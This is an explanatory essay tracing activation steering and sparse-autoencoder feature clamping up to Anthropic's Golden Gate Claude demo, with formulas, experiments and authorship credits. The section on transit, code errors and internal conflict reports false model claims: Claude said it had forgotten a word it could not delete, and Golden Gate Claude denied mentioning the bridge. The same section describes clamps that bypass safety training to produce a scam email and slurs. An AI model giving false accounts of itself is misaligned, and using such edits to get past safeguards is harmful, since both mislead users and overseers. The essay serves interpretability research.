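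Steering seemed to reduce general ability only slightly. On a version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the unsteered 13B model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63, and the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 across the steering vectors. The test offered only two answers per question, so guessing would give 0.5 and the model had little room to get worse. Rimsky and colleagues used multipliers of only 1 and −1 in these comparisons, and warned that very large multipliers often damaged the model badly.

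Contrastive activation addition came only partly from outside Anthropic. Two of the paper's six authors, Meg Tong and Evan Hubinger, listed Anthropic as their affiliation in December 2023, and many of the questions came from a dataset that Anthropic had published. Some Anthropic employees were therefore working on activation steering at least five months before the Golden Gate Claude demonstration. *Scaling Monosemanticity* lists neither Tong nor Hubinger as an author, however, so this does not show that the people who built Golden Gate Claude learned steering from them.

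The same year, Zou and colleagues published *Representation Engineering*, a broader programme for finding and controlling concepts such as honesty and emotions inside language models. According to *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), they collected activations under contrasting stimuli and extracted the leading principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most. Rimsky and colleagues write that Zou's team then used vectors derived from such data to steer behaviour. Like the other two methods, this one requires choosing the concept in advance.

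A list of open problems in activation engineering, posted soon after the activation addition work, suggested getting around that requirement by decomposing the residual stream over a batch of inputs, for example with PCA, and steering with the resulting directions. An SAE provides such a decomposition.

### Removing features from a classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, March 2024) presented a practical use for SAE features that did not require knowing in advance what to look for. The researchers were from Northeastern University, MIT and the Technion, except for one who was independent. They trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-70M, closely following the method that Bricken and colleagues had published at Anthropic five months earlier.

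They wanted to know which of the many thousands of features mattered for a given output. Take the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let *m* be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is" as the next word. A feature's indirect effect is the change in *m* when the model reads "The teacher" but the feature takes the value it has on "The teachers". Running the model once for every feature would take too long, so the simplest version of their method estimates the effect from the gradient, the rate at which *m* changes as the feature's activation *a* changes:

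$$\text{indirect effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\left(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

If a feature's activation is 2 on "The teacher" and 5 on "The teachers", and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.4 × (5 − 2) = 1.2 in favour of "are". A single backward pass gives the gradients for all features. In practice, Marks and colleagues averaged the gradient over several points between the two values, which is slower but more accurate.

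They applied this to a classifier, built on Pythia-70M, that was meant to tell professors from nurses. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier could do well by learning gender alone, and it mostly did. On balanced data, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9%. From the features that most influenced the classifier, a human reviewer then picked out those that seemed irrelevant to the task. After the researchers set these features to zero, accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance. Retraining the classifier afterwards raised accuracy on profession to 93.1%.

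Setting a feature to zero for every input is arithmetically the same as clamping it at zero. Unlike Golden Gate Claude, the experiment did not involve amplification or free-running text. But its evidence is better than a handful of sampled completions, because the researchers measured the change on data with known answers, and the person choosing the features did not need balanced data.

The SAEs failed to reconstruct part of each activation, which accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance. Marks and colleagues kept this part in the model as a separate error term. In a test on subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms explained most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because one error term can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the residual stream's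 error terms severely disrupted the model, which is another reason to keep them when steering.

### Google DeepMind's anger feature

On 19 April 2024 Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda published a comparison of an SAE feature with one of Turner and colleagues' original vectors. It appeared in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a collection of short pieces that the team did not consider ready for a paper. The work came from another frontier laboratory rather than from independent researchers.

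Conmy and Nanda cited the Pythia paper by Cunningham and colleagues and Joseph Bloom's 2024 SAEs for GPT-2 Small as their inspiration for training SAEs on the residual stream. GPT-2 Small is a much smaller model in the same family as GPT-2 XL. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, hosted early SAEs of this kind.

The DeepMind SAEs had 131,072 features, about 80 times the width of GPT-2 XL's residual stream, with around 60 active on a typical token. When the researchers replaced the stream at layer 20 with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's loss rose from 2.88 to 3.06. Deleting the stream pushed the loss above 10, so by the usual measure the SAE recovered about 97.5% of what the stream contributed. That percentage is less impressive than it looks, because few things damage a model as much as deleting its entire residual stream. Most of the SAE's features were also dead,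 meaning they never activated, and Conmy and Nanda did not think the SAE was particularly good.

They ran it on "Anger", the first half of the original steering pair, and looked at which features were active on the token "ger". The most active one accounted for 16% of the summed feature activations there. The text that activated it most and the words it made more likely both suggested that it represented anger. They then multiplied this feature's decoder direction by a coefficient and added it at the token "think" in "I think you're", where the "ger" part of the original vector would go.

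To compare the feature with the original vector, they measured how well each one steered the model and how much damage it did. The first measure was the proportion of sampled continuations that contained at least one word from a list of anger-related words. The second was the model's average loss on ordinary text similar to its training data, with the vector added near the start and only the tokens after the edited positions counted. They didn't score the model on its own steered output, because a model that had collapsed into repeating one word would predict that word very well and get a low loss despite the damage.

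With either method, a huge coefficient fills the text with angry words but badly damages the model, and a tiny one does neither. Conmy and Nanda therefore tried a range of coefficients for each vector and plotted the best trade-offs. They called the anger feature a Pareto improvement over the full vector because it could produce more angry continuations with the same damage, or the same number with less damage.

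So a component with only 16% of the activation on its token worked better than the whole vector. Conmy and Nanda's other findings suggest a reason. They found features with large values that were active on more than half of all tokens, and another that responded to tokens simply because they came early in a text. These appear in the activations for nearly any prompt, and subtracting a second prompt's activations mostly cancels them. Turner and colleagues had found that a raw "Love" vector failed without such a subtraction. A single decoder direction leaves out most of this material, so it doesn't need an opposite prompt.

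The continuations contained the most angry words when Conmy and Nanda added the feature with a length of 820, just over 30 times its value on "ger", which was therefore about 27. The feature might reach a higher value on other tokens or prompts, so this multiple is not directly comparable to a multiple of a feature's maximum. Even at this strength, the first four continuations they displayed were grammatical, if not always sensible. All four insulted the reader, but the word list missed one because it did not include "fool", so the first measure probably understates how often the steering worked.

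Conmy and Nanda steered with an SAE feature but did not clamp it. They added a fixed amount at one token and made no further changes. Adding the same amount at every token would still differ from clamping. If a feature is 2 on one token and 5 on the next, adding 8 gives 10 and 13, while clamping it to 10 gives 10 on both tokens.

| | Model | Source of the direction | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Difference between two prompts | Add at the first few tokens of the prompt |
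| Rimsky and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat | Average difference over many pairs | Add at every token after the user's prompt |
| Marks and colleagues | Pythia-70M | SAE features | Set chosen features to zero |
| Google DeepMind | GPT-2 XL | One SAE feature | Add at one token of the prompt |

Between them, these four projects had used an SAE feature to push a model towards a topic or mood, fixed features at a set value, and steered a chatbot at every token of its reply. None of them held an SAE feature at a high value throughout a chatbot's conversation. Someone who had read all four could have combined these techniques without a new idea, but would still have needed an SAE for a capable chatbot.

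### The wedding vector

Conmy and Nanda's second test was less successful. They tried to work out which features made another of Turner and colleagues' vectors steer the model. This vector was the difference between "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly".

The SAE split it into pieces that mostly made sense but were often very low-level. At the token "weddings" there were two strong features for the word itself, one for plurals, one for words ending in "dings" after "Wed", and one that the researchers could not interpret. At "constantly" there were features for that word, for similar words such as "routinely", and for the ending "-ly". A single feature had represented the whole mood of anger, but this topic was spread over several features for words and parts of words, much as Anthropic's larger dictionaries had split base64 into several features.

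The researchers first kept only seven features whose meaning seemed relevant: three for weddings, two for talking about something and two for "constantly". This did worse than the original vector at every strength. They then ran both prompts through the SAE and subtracted one reconstruction from the other, without choosing any features. The result performed about as well as the original vector, somewhat worse at medium strengths and slightly better at small and large ones. The reconstruction therefore kept most of what made the vector work, and the researchers had picked the wrong features from it.

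When Conmy and Nanda searched for the missing parts, they found that some of the important features were active at the end of the second prompt, which they were subtracting. Including the strongest three or five of these features improved the vector drastically. The first few seemed related to the word "constantly", and Conmy and Nanda could not say why subtracting them helped so much. They acknowledged that the way they measured performance might partly explain the improvement.

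The wedding experiment shows that a set of sensible feature labels can be a poor guide to what a vector does to the output, which is a problem for anyone who wants to steer by reading labels. Anger was the easier case, with a single strong feature whose effect matched its label. Two examples are too few to say which is more typical.

The SAE did help with the wedding vector in another way. The shorter prompt needed extra spaces to match the length of the longer one, and those spaces had left their own features in the vector. Conmy and Nanda removed the two corresponding directions from the original vector, leaving everything else in place, including whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. For a single direction **d** of length 1, this means replacing the vector **v** with

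$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$$

The cleaned vector gave a better trade-off than the original. One reader suggested that averaging over many pairs of prompts, as Rimsky and colleagues had done, might cancel such irrelevant features anyway. The team had not tried this, so the experiment did not test whether an SAE feature would beat a carefully made contrastive vector. Anthropic later compared the two itself.

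Conmy and Nanda called their work one of the first examples of SAEs having any success in giving better control of language models. The word "better" distinguishes their claim from Anthropic's pinned samples, which were six months older but were not compared with another steering method. DeepMind's researchers also scored steered text using lists of target words, as they noted *Codebook Features* had done. In its summary of the update, Google DeepMind said it expected to be wrong about at least some of the results.

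The DeepMind team was in touch with Anthropic's and modelled its update on Anthropic's monthly ones. It thanked Josh Batson, a co-author of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for helping to clarify the explanation of the two steering measures, and Adly Templeton for raising a concern about another part of the update. Batson had therefore seen the anger and wedding experiments, though it is unclear from the acknowledgement whether this was before or after publication. *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out the following month, which left little time to borrow the basic technique from DeepMind's post. Anthropic also had no need to borrow it, because it had already raised SAE features to high values in October 2023.

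## The clamp in Claude 3 Sonnet and the public demo, May 2024

Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* on 21 May 2024, about a month after Google DeepMind's update, and put Golden Gate Claude online two days later. The researchers had studied the version of Claude 3 Sonnet released on 4 March, which was the finished chatbot rather than the base model. Templeton and colleagues did not reveal the model's size.

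### Three dictionaries for one layer

Anthropic had trained SAEs on MLP neurons in its one-layer model, but in Claude 3 Sonnet it trained them on the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream has fewer entries than an MLP layer, so its SAEs take less compute to train and run, and the researchers expected the middle of the model to contain abstract concepts. They also worried that a large model might build up a single feature over several layers. The residual stream combines what those layers add, although at the middle of the model it still lacks anything that later layers contribute.

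The team trained dictionaries of three sizes, all with λ = 5. The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger dictionary gets fewer steps. To find the best balance, the team trained dictionaries with many combinations of the two and fitted curves to the results. As computation increased, the loss fell roughly as a power law, and the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. The team used these curves to decide how long to train the largest dictionary. Dictionaries with a lower loss tended to have more interpretable features, but the team had little confidence that the loss was the best possible measure of quality.

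| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. The team counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live features, because so many of its features were dead.

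Dictionaries with more live features can have features for rarer concepts. The team checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A dictionary was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training text passed a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that threshold is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. Smaller dictionaries tend to represent the same concepts with broader features. The 1M dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the 4M dictionary had two, and the 34M dictionary had eleven more specific ones.

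Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. They thought a full set of features would probably be orders of magnitude larger. A demonstration with a London borough might therefore have failed because the dictionary had no feature for that borough.

### How Anthropic identified the bridge feature

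The bridge feature has the label 34M/31164353, which gives its dictionary and its number within it. With millions of candidates to search, the researchers usually looked for a feature by giving the model a short text about a concept and listing the features that were most active. On the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", this one came first. The next four responded to:

- the word "bridge" in several languages
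- words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

Ranking first on one phrase is not enough to show that a feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, so the researchers also checked whether the bridge was present when the feature was active. They took roughly 1,000 activations from the SAE's training data and asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, to rate how well each piece of text fitted the feature's proposed meaning. A score of 0 meant that the feature was unrelated to the text, 1 that the connection was vague or far from the highlighted words, 2 that it was loose, and 3 that the feature cleanly identified the text. The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand.

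Essentially all of the strongest activations were on references to the bridge. Weaker ones were also on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The researchers did not know why. A weak activation might represent uncertainty or a loose association, the SAE might have separated the features imperfectly, or the feature's label might be slightly wrong. They were reassured that the strong activations were the specific ones, because those affect the model's behavior most. They had chosen this feature because its meaning was easy to check, so its good score doesn't show how well a typical feature would score.

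Testing whether the feature responds every time the bridge comes up is harder. As a basic check, the team gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in other languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every example. The team also tried a picture of the bridge, setting aside features that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift because some features respond to almost any image. Of the rest, the bridge feature was the most active, followed by two features, for places in San Francisco and for San Francisco phone numbers.

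The photograph of the bridge is the most convincing of these tests. SAEs trained on random transformers can produce features that look interpretable because they follow patterns in text. But the dictionary's training data contained no images, so a feature that only tracked patterns in text should not respond to a photograph. Claude 3 Sonnet itself must have linked the bridge's name and its picture before the middle layer.

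The feature is also unlikely to correspond to a single neuron. The researchers compared a random set of features from the 1M dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. Anthropic described the bridge feature as a combination of neurons when it announced the demo.

### The clamp step by step

All these tests concern what activates the feature. To find out what the feature does to the model's output, the researchers clamped it. For every input and at every token, they carried out the same steps:

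1. Run the model as usual up to the middle layer, which gives a residual stream vector **x**.
2. Run the SAE on **x** to get the feature activations and the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$.
3. Subtract the reconstruction from **x** to get the reconstruction error, **e**.
4. Change the activation of the chosen feature to a fixed number *c*, leave all other activations alone, and run the decoder again.
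5. Add **e** back to the new reconstruction.
6. Put the result into the residual stream in place of **x** and run the remaining layers.

These steps reduce to a much simpler formula. Let feature *i* be the one to clamp, and let **r** stand for the rest of the reconstruction, meaning the decoder's constant and the contributions of all the other features. The original vector is then

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{r} + f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{e}$$

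After the clamp, feature *i* contributes $c\,\mathbf{d}_i$, while **r** and **e** are the same as before:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{r} + c\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{e}$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes **r** and **e**, which leaves

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

The clamp therefore moves the vector along the feature's decoder direction, far enough to change the feature's activation from its current value to *c*. This is the patching formula from the Pythia paper, applied to a single feature with a constant target.

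A poor reconstruction need not damage the model's output, because whatever the SAE missed is in **e**, which is added back into the stream unchanged. The clamp also doesn't require computing the other 34 million or so activations. It needs only the feature's encoder weights and bias, which are used to compute $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, and its decoder direction. A company could therefore serve a clamped model to the public at almost no extra cost, although Anthropic has not said whether it used this shortcut.

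The edit uses the decoder direction rather than the encoder weights because the two serve different purposes. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which adopts the clamp from Templeton and colleagues, argues that encoder weights may contain more than the signal of interest, since they serve to discriminate. In the small example from earlier, adding ten times feature 1's encoder weights, (1, −0.75, 0), to the stream would also lower it by 7.5 along the second axis, which is unrelated to the feature.

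### Clamping and adding a fixed vector

On a token where the feature is inactive, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is zero and the formula becomes $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + c\,\mathbf{d}_i$, so the clamp adds a fixed vector. Where the feature is already active, the clamp adds less.

In the small example, the vector (3, 4, 1) gives feature 1 an activation of 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0. Clamping the feature to 10 adds 10 × (1, 0, 0), which gives (13, 4, 1). On the vector (5, 4, 1), the activation is 2, so the clamp adds only 8 × (1, 0, 0), which again gives (13, 4, 1). Adding a fixed (10, 0, 0) to both vectors would give (13, 4, 1) and (15, 4, 1).

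The clamp has made the two vectors identical, because they differed only in how active feature 1 was. In the same way, once the bridge feature has a fixed value, it no longer gives the later layers of Claude 3 Sonnet any information about whether the text mentions the bridge. That information can then come only from other features, such as the one for phrases involving "Golden Gate", or from the reconstruction error.

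How much this matters depends on the strength of the clamp. Templeton and colleagues measured strength in multiples of the highest activation they had observed for a feature in the SAE's training data. In those units, the clamp adds the following amounts:

| Activation before the clamp | Clamp at 2× | Clamp at 5× | Clamp at 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

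At 2×, the clamp adds half as much on a token that strongly activates the feature as on one where the feature is inactive. At 10×, it adds only a tenth less, so a strong clamp is very close to adding a fixed vector at every token. Rimsky and colleagues had done almost that to Llama 2 Chat in 2023, but they added the vector only after the user's prompt.

Anthropic's method also applies the clamp at the tokens of the user's prompt, so the later layers process even the question with the bridge feature turned up. Information in a transformer moves upwards through the layers and forwards through the text, so the clamp can affect the layers below the middle only through words the model has already written. If a clamped model mentions fog, the lower layers process "fog" on the next step just as they would if a person had typed it. The clamp doesn't change the model's weights, and switching it off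 restores the ordinary model.

### How strong the clamp has to be

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the research, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, researchers asked the model about its physical form. The ordinary model replied that it was an AI model and had none, but with the feature amplified, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

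The researchers typically had to clamp a feature beyond its normal range to get interesting results. They suspected this was because they were changing only one feature at a time. When someone writes about the bridge, the later layers receive the bridge feature together with related ones, such as those for bridge names and famous landmarks. A clamp changes only the bridge feature, so it may have to be much stronger to have the same effect. This explanation is plausible, but the team did not report testing it, for example by raising several related features together to ordinary values.

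At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model usually produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated indefinitely. Templeton and colleagues do not explain why. One likely reason is that most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it. If one vector is far longer than everything else in the stream, rescaling shrinks the rest almost to nothing, leaving the later layers with little information about the question or the text so far. The team typically experimented with values between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and the best setting varied from feature to feature.

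A feature can be clamped to a negative value even though the encoder never returns a negative activation. The same formula then subtracts a multiple of the decoder direction.

Because steering needed such high values, it is weaker evidence about how the ordinary model works. Templeton and colleagues considered it compelling evidence that their labels matched the way the model uses its features. The test was fair in one important respect, because they had labelled the features using only text that activated them, then turned them on in text where they were inactive, and the output changed as the labels predicted. But the bridge feature was clamped at 10 times the highest value it reached in the training data. The experiment shows that the bridge direction pushes the output towards the bridge when it is extremely strong, and we have to assume that it has a similar but weaker effect at normal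 values. The researchers also presented chosen examples and did not report what proportion of features steered the model as expected. Their comparison with steering vectors made from a few prompts covered only seven cases, and they described it as qualitative.

### Transit, code errors and internal conflict

The paper's other clamps help show whether the bridge was a special case. The 1M dictionary has a feature for transit infrastructure, which responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes. Clamping this feature to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge in an answer where it otherwise would not have. That result fits the label "transit infrastructure", but it would fit "bridges" or "crossings" just as well.

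The researchers tested a feature for errors in code more carefully. They first noticed it in a short Python function for adding two numbers, with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". The feature was active on the same misspelling in C and Scheme code, but not in ordinary English. It was also active on errors other than misspellings, such as dividing by zero.

They then clamped the feature to 3 times its maximum, and the model produced an error message for a correct version of the function. With the feature at −5 times the maximum, the model was given the buggy version and predicted the result of the correct one. When the researchers added the symbol that prompts for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function without the bug, though they noted that this result depended on the details of the prompt.

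This is better evidence than a change of subject. If the feature only made the model more likely to write about errors, that would explain the invented error message, but it would not so easily explain why the model gave the right answer to faulty code when the feature was turned down. The outcome is also easy to check, since the function either works or it doesn't. A feature for addition had a similar effect. When it was clamped to 5 times its maximum, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2, and described the function as returning the sum of its inputs.

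The third case came from a search for signs of dishonesty. The researchers asked the model to forget a word. By default, it replied that it had, although a transformer cannot delete a word from its input. They found that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before this reply. When they clamped the feature to only twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

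Templeton and colleagues used this example to illustrate the advantage of an unsupervised method, since they might not have thought to look for internal conflict in advance. One prompt is not enough to show that the feature works as a lie detector, because it doesn't establish how often the feature is active when the model is truthful, or whether clamping it would correct other false answers.

Some clamps had to overcome the model's safety training. With a feature for scam emails clamped at 10 times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a request for a million dollars, which it would normally have refused to do. A feature related to hatred and slurs, clamped at 20 times its maximum, made the model alternate between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it. The researchers found this unnerving. The control was also incomplete, because the clamp produced hateful text but did not stop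 the model from reacting to that text as it had learned to.

### Twenty-four hours online

The public could talk to Golden Gate Claude by clicking a picture of the bridge on Anthropic's chatbot website. Anthropic wanted people to see what its interpretability research could do. The company warned that the model might behave in "unexpected—even jarring—ways".

Anthropic also said in the announcement that it had not asked the model to play a part or used a system prompt, which is text that a developer adds to every conversation, to tell it to pretend to be a bridge. Nor had it fine-tuned the model, which would have meant training it further on new examples. Each of these methods could also produce a chatbot that talks constantly about a bridge, so a visitor could not have told from the replies alone which method Anthropic had used. The evidence that it used a clamp is its own description and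 the experiments in the paper.

Anthropic called the clamp "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That describes the edit, which moves the residual stream along a single direction, better than it describes the effect. Features with related meanings have similar decoder directions, and near the bridge feature the researchers found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park next to the bridge. Moving the stream far along the bridge direction therefore also moves it some way along theirs. The clamp also applied to every token, whatever the conversation was about.

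The replies that people saved show the model mixing the bridge into its answers to unrelated requests. When Willison asked for a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, the reply kept the form of a recipe and some of its steps, but described the thing being coated partly as a bridge. The instructions were to wipe away any fog, pour the warm chocolate over "the bridge/brick combination" and let it dry, after which pedestrians would still be able to walk along it.

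riceissa (2024), in *golden gate claude, round 1*, posted a longer conversation on 24 May. A notice with the replies described the model as experimental and told users not to expect "reasonable" answers. Asked who it was, the model gave its name as Claude, said that Anthropic had created it, and added that the Golden Gate Bridge particularly fascinated it. The user then asked why it was obsessed with the bridge. It denied having any obsession, and went on to claim that its first message, which had welcomed the user to the Golden Gate Bridge, had not mentioned the bridge at all.

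The user next proposed a game in which the model had to avoid mentioning San Francisco or the bridge for ten replies. The model agreed and wrote that it would avoid "the iconic San Francisco bridge". It lost every one of several rounds. When the user asked where it was, it first described a bright orange colour and churning fog as hints that it was nowhere near San Francisco. In a later round it placed itself on the Pacific coast, with the Golden Gate Bridge rising to the west. After the user pointed this out, it replied that it could not resist mentioning the bridge and gave up the game.

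The model evidently understood the rule, since it repeated it, sometimes described the bridge instead of naming it, and usually agreed when told that it had lost. The clamp pushed the model towards the bridge, but the model could still follow the conversation. Its false claim about the first message is harder to interpret. The clamp hides one signal that the bridge is present in the text, so it might have made earlier mentions harder for the model to notice. But chatbots without a clamp also make false claims about what they have written, and one conversation isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

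UCSF Neuro AI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (2024) playfully presented replies from the demo to Claude 3 Opus as an interview between a neurologist and a patient with dementia. Some replies came from the blog author's own conversations and some from social media. Claude 3 Opus listed symptoms including perseveration, or returning to the same subject after the conversation has moved on, and confabulation, the production of false memories and beliefs. It suggested two forms of dementia as possible diagnoses. The diagnosis means very little because the patient had already been described as having dementia, but the list describes the replies reasonably well. Claude 3 Opus also noted that grammar and fluency were intact, so the clamp was clearly well below the strength at which the model would have broken down into repetition.

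Willison noticed that the model had gone about 24 hours after its release. (The UCSF blog describes the demo as lasting a few days, which is probably a slip.)

### What Anthropic did not disclose

The announcement refers readers to the paper but doesn't give the strength of the clamp in the public version. A strength of 10× is plausible, because the paper reports the model identifying itself as the bridge at that setting, but the recorded conversations are not enough to confirm it. In riceissa's conversation, the model called itself an artificial intelligence without a physical form, which might suggest a weaker clamp. But the user had asked who it was, whereas Anthropic's example was a question about its physical form, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Anthropic also said only that the model would "likely" say it imagined itself looking like the bridge.

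Anthropic also did not publish the dictionary or the bridge feature's decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged withholding the model's size, leaving the units off some plots and using a simplified tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens) because Claude 3 Sonnet was proprietary. "Ten times the maximum" is a relative measure, so without knowing the maximum, nobody outside the company can calculate how long the added vector was compared with the rest of the residual stream. That ratio is needed to compare its strength with that of the vectors Turner and colleagues or Google DeepMind had used.

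Outsiders had the formula and could read the general recipe for the SAE, but they could not check the demo or repeat it on the same model. They had to train or borrow an SAE for a different model and look for a suitable feature in it. Well over a year later, dlouapre, writing on the AI platform Hugging Face, knew of nobody who had publicly reproduced Golden Gate Claude. Using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, dlouapre tried to make an Eiffel Tower version and found it harder than one might expect.

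## Who built the steering and what it took from outside

Outsiders cannot inspect the clamping code, so the best evidence of where the clamp came from is *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which cites earlier steering work and lists each author's contributions.

### What the paper cites

When the paper introduces clamping, it presents the technique as building on "a long history of modifying feature activations to test causal theories" and on other approaches to steering. The sentence gives no examples of those causal tests and refers readers to the related-work section. An edition from May 2026 numbers its references, so one can see which works that section cites for steering:

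- For changing a language model's activations to influence its behaviour, it cites activation addition by Turner and colleagues, contrastive activation addition by Rimsky and colleagues, the method that Li and colleagues developed in 2023, and a paper by Marks and Tegmark on how models represent truth.
- For the older practice of steering image generators, it cites papers from 2015, 2017 and 2019.
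- For steering with features from a learned dictionary, it cites *Codebook Features*, *Sparse Feature Circuits*, and Conmy and Nanda's April 2024 post from Google DeepMind.
- It also cites a method for erasing a concept from a model's activations, and *Representation Engineering* for related ideas.

The DeepMind post is on the reference list, but it may not have been there originally. The sentence about dictionary features was already in the version of 21 May 2024, but somebody has since revised the list, which now gives a 2025 publication for one paper. When the post was added matters little for whether Anthropic knew of DeepMind's experiment, since DeepMind had thanked Josh Batson for help in explaining it.

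Chris Olah wrote the related-work section and cited the activation addition paper, which he already knew from commenting on a draft. Jack Lindsey led the steering experiments. The citations don't show what he had read when he began them, because authors also cite similar work that they find after finishing their own.

*Codebook Features* only partly counts as outside work. It uses a variant of dictionary learning in which each feature is either on or off. Its first author, Alex Tamkin, also co-authored Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, and both papers date from October 2023. The contrastive activation addition paper also had two co-authors who worked at Anthropic. Activation addition and DeepMind's anger feature are the clearest cases of outside work among the published steering methods closest to Golden Gate Claude.

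Templeton and colleagues used an outside method directly in one place, making contrastive steering vectors for seven concepts to test whether SAE features had any advantage. The vectors were a baseline for the clamp, so their use doesn't show that the clamp itself came from the same source.

### Who made the tools

To steer with an SAE, researchers need code that can read and change a model's activations, a running copy of the SAE, and a way to choose a feature and a value for it. The paper's contribution statement credits people with each of these.

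Andy Jones extended Anthropic's existing code for recording activations and injecting them into the model. The stated purpose was causal analysis, which means changing something inside the model to see what it affects. Brian Chen and Emmanuel Ameisen built on his work to make tools for removing features and tracing their effects. The steering tool presumably used his code too, because a clamp has to put an edited vector back into the residual stream, though this isn't explicit in the statement.

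Jonathan Marcus and Tom Henighan wrote a basic server that ran the SAE, and several of the team's other tools used it. Lindsey then created the steering interface with help from Marcus, and Tom Conerly made it faster, which shortened its development time. Lindsey also led the steering experiments and made the comparison with contrastive vectors. Tamkin and Monte MacDiarmid contributed examples.

Henighan is the clearest link to Anthropic's earlier clamping. In October 2023, he produced the samples from the one-layer model with features held at fixed values. By May 2024 he was leading the dictionary learning project, and he was in charge when Lindsey built a tool for clamping features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

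Much of the other work went into making the SAE large enough. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), published three weeks after the demo, gives the example of shuffling. The activations that train an SAE have to be in random order, or the SAE may learn patterns that come only from the data's order. At first the team could shuffle everything on a single GPU. As the data grew, they divided the output among many jobs, but each job still had to read the whole dataset. By the time of *Towards Monosemanticity*, the dataset had reached 100 terabytes, and shuffling had become a major problem that could take days.

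The team found a method for shuffling the data in a blog post by Jane Street, a trading firm, and extended it. Each job reads only its own share of the data, shuffles it, and splits it across a number of files. The first files from all the jobs together make up the first part of the shuffled dataset, but the data within that part still needs to be shuffled. If the part fits on one machine, the machine shuffles it. If not, the team repeats the process. With 100 gigabytes of memory per job and 100 files, each extra pass multiplies the amount of data they can handle by 100.

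This is a documented case of Anthropic taking a technique from outside for the same project, though the technique is unrelated to steering. The company volunteered this in a post aimed at recruiting engineers. Other documented cases are the credits to Conjecture for focusing on SAEs and to Hobbhahn for observations that led to a design change. The contribution statement, the paper's acknowledgements and the engineering post contain no comparable credit for the steering interface.

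### Researchers who had worked on similar methods

In April 2024 Anthropic estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in the world in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Its own team had 17 people and had hired ten people in 2023. In a field this small, some of the people who built Anthropic's tools had probably worked on similar ones before.

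| | Related work | Credited work on *Scaling Monosemanticity* |
|---|---|---|
| Hoagy Cunningham | SAEs and feature patching in Pythia | Tested the use of the residual stream; measured how completely the features covered a topic; helped build displays of active features |
| Monte MacDiarmid | Activation addition | Used Claude to write prompts for finding features; helped find safety-related features; contributed steering examples |
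| Alex Tamkin | *Codebook Features* | Helped find safety-related features; contributed steering examples |
| Callum McDougall | Open-source viewer for SAE features | Explored groups of similar features; refined a set of geography features |

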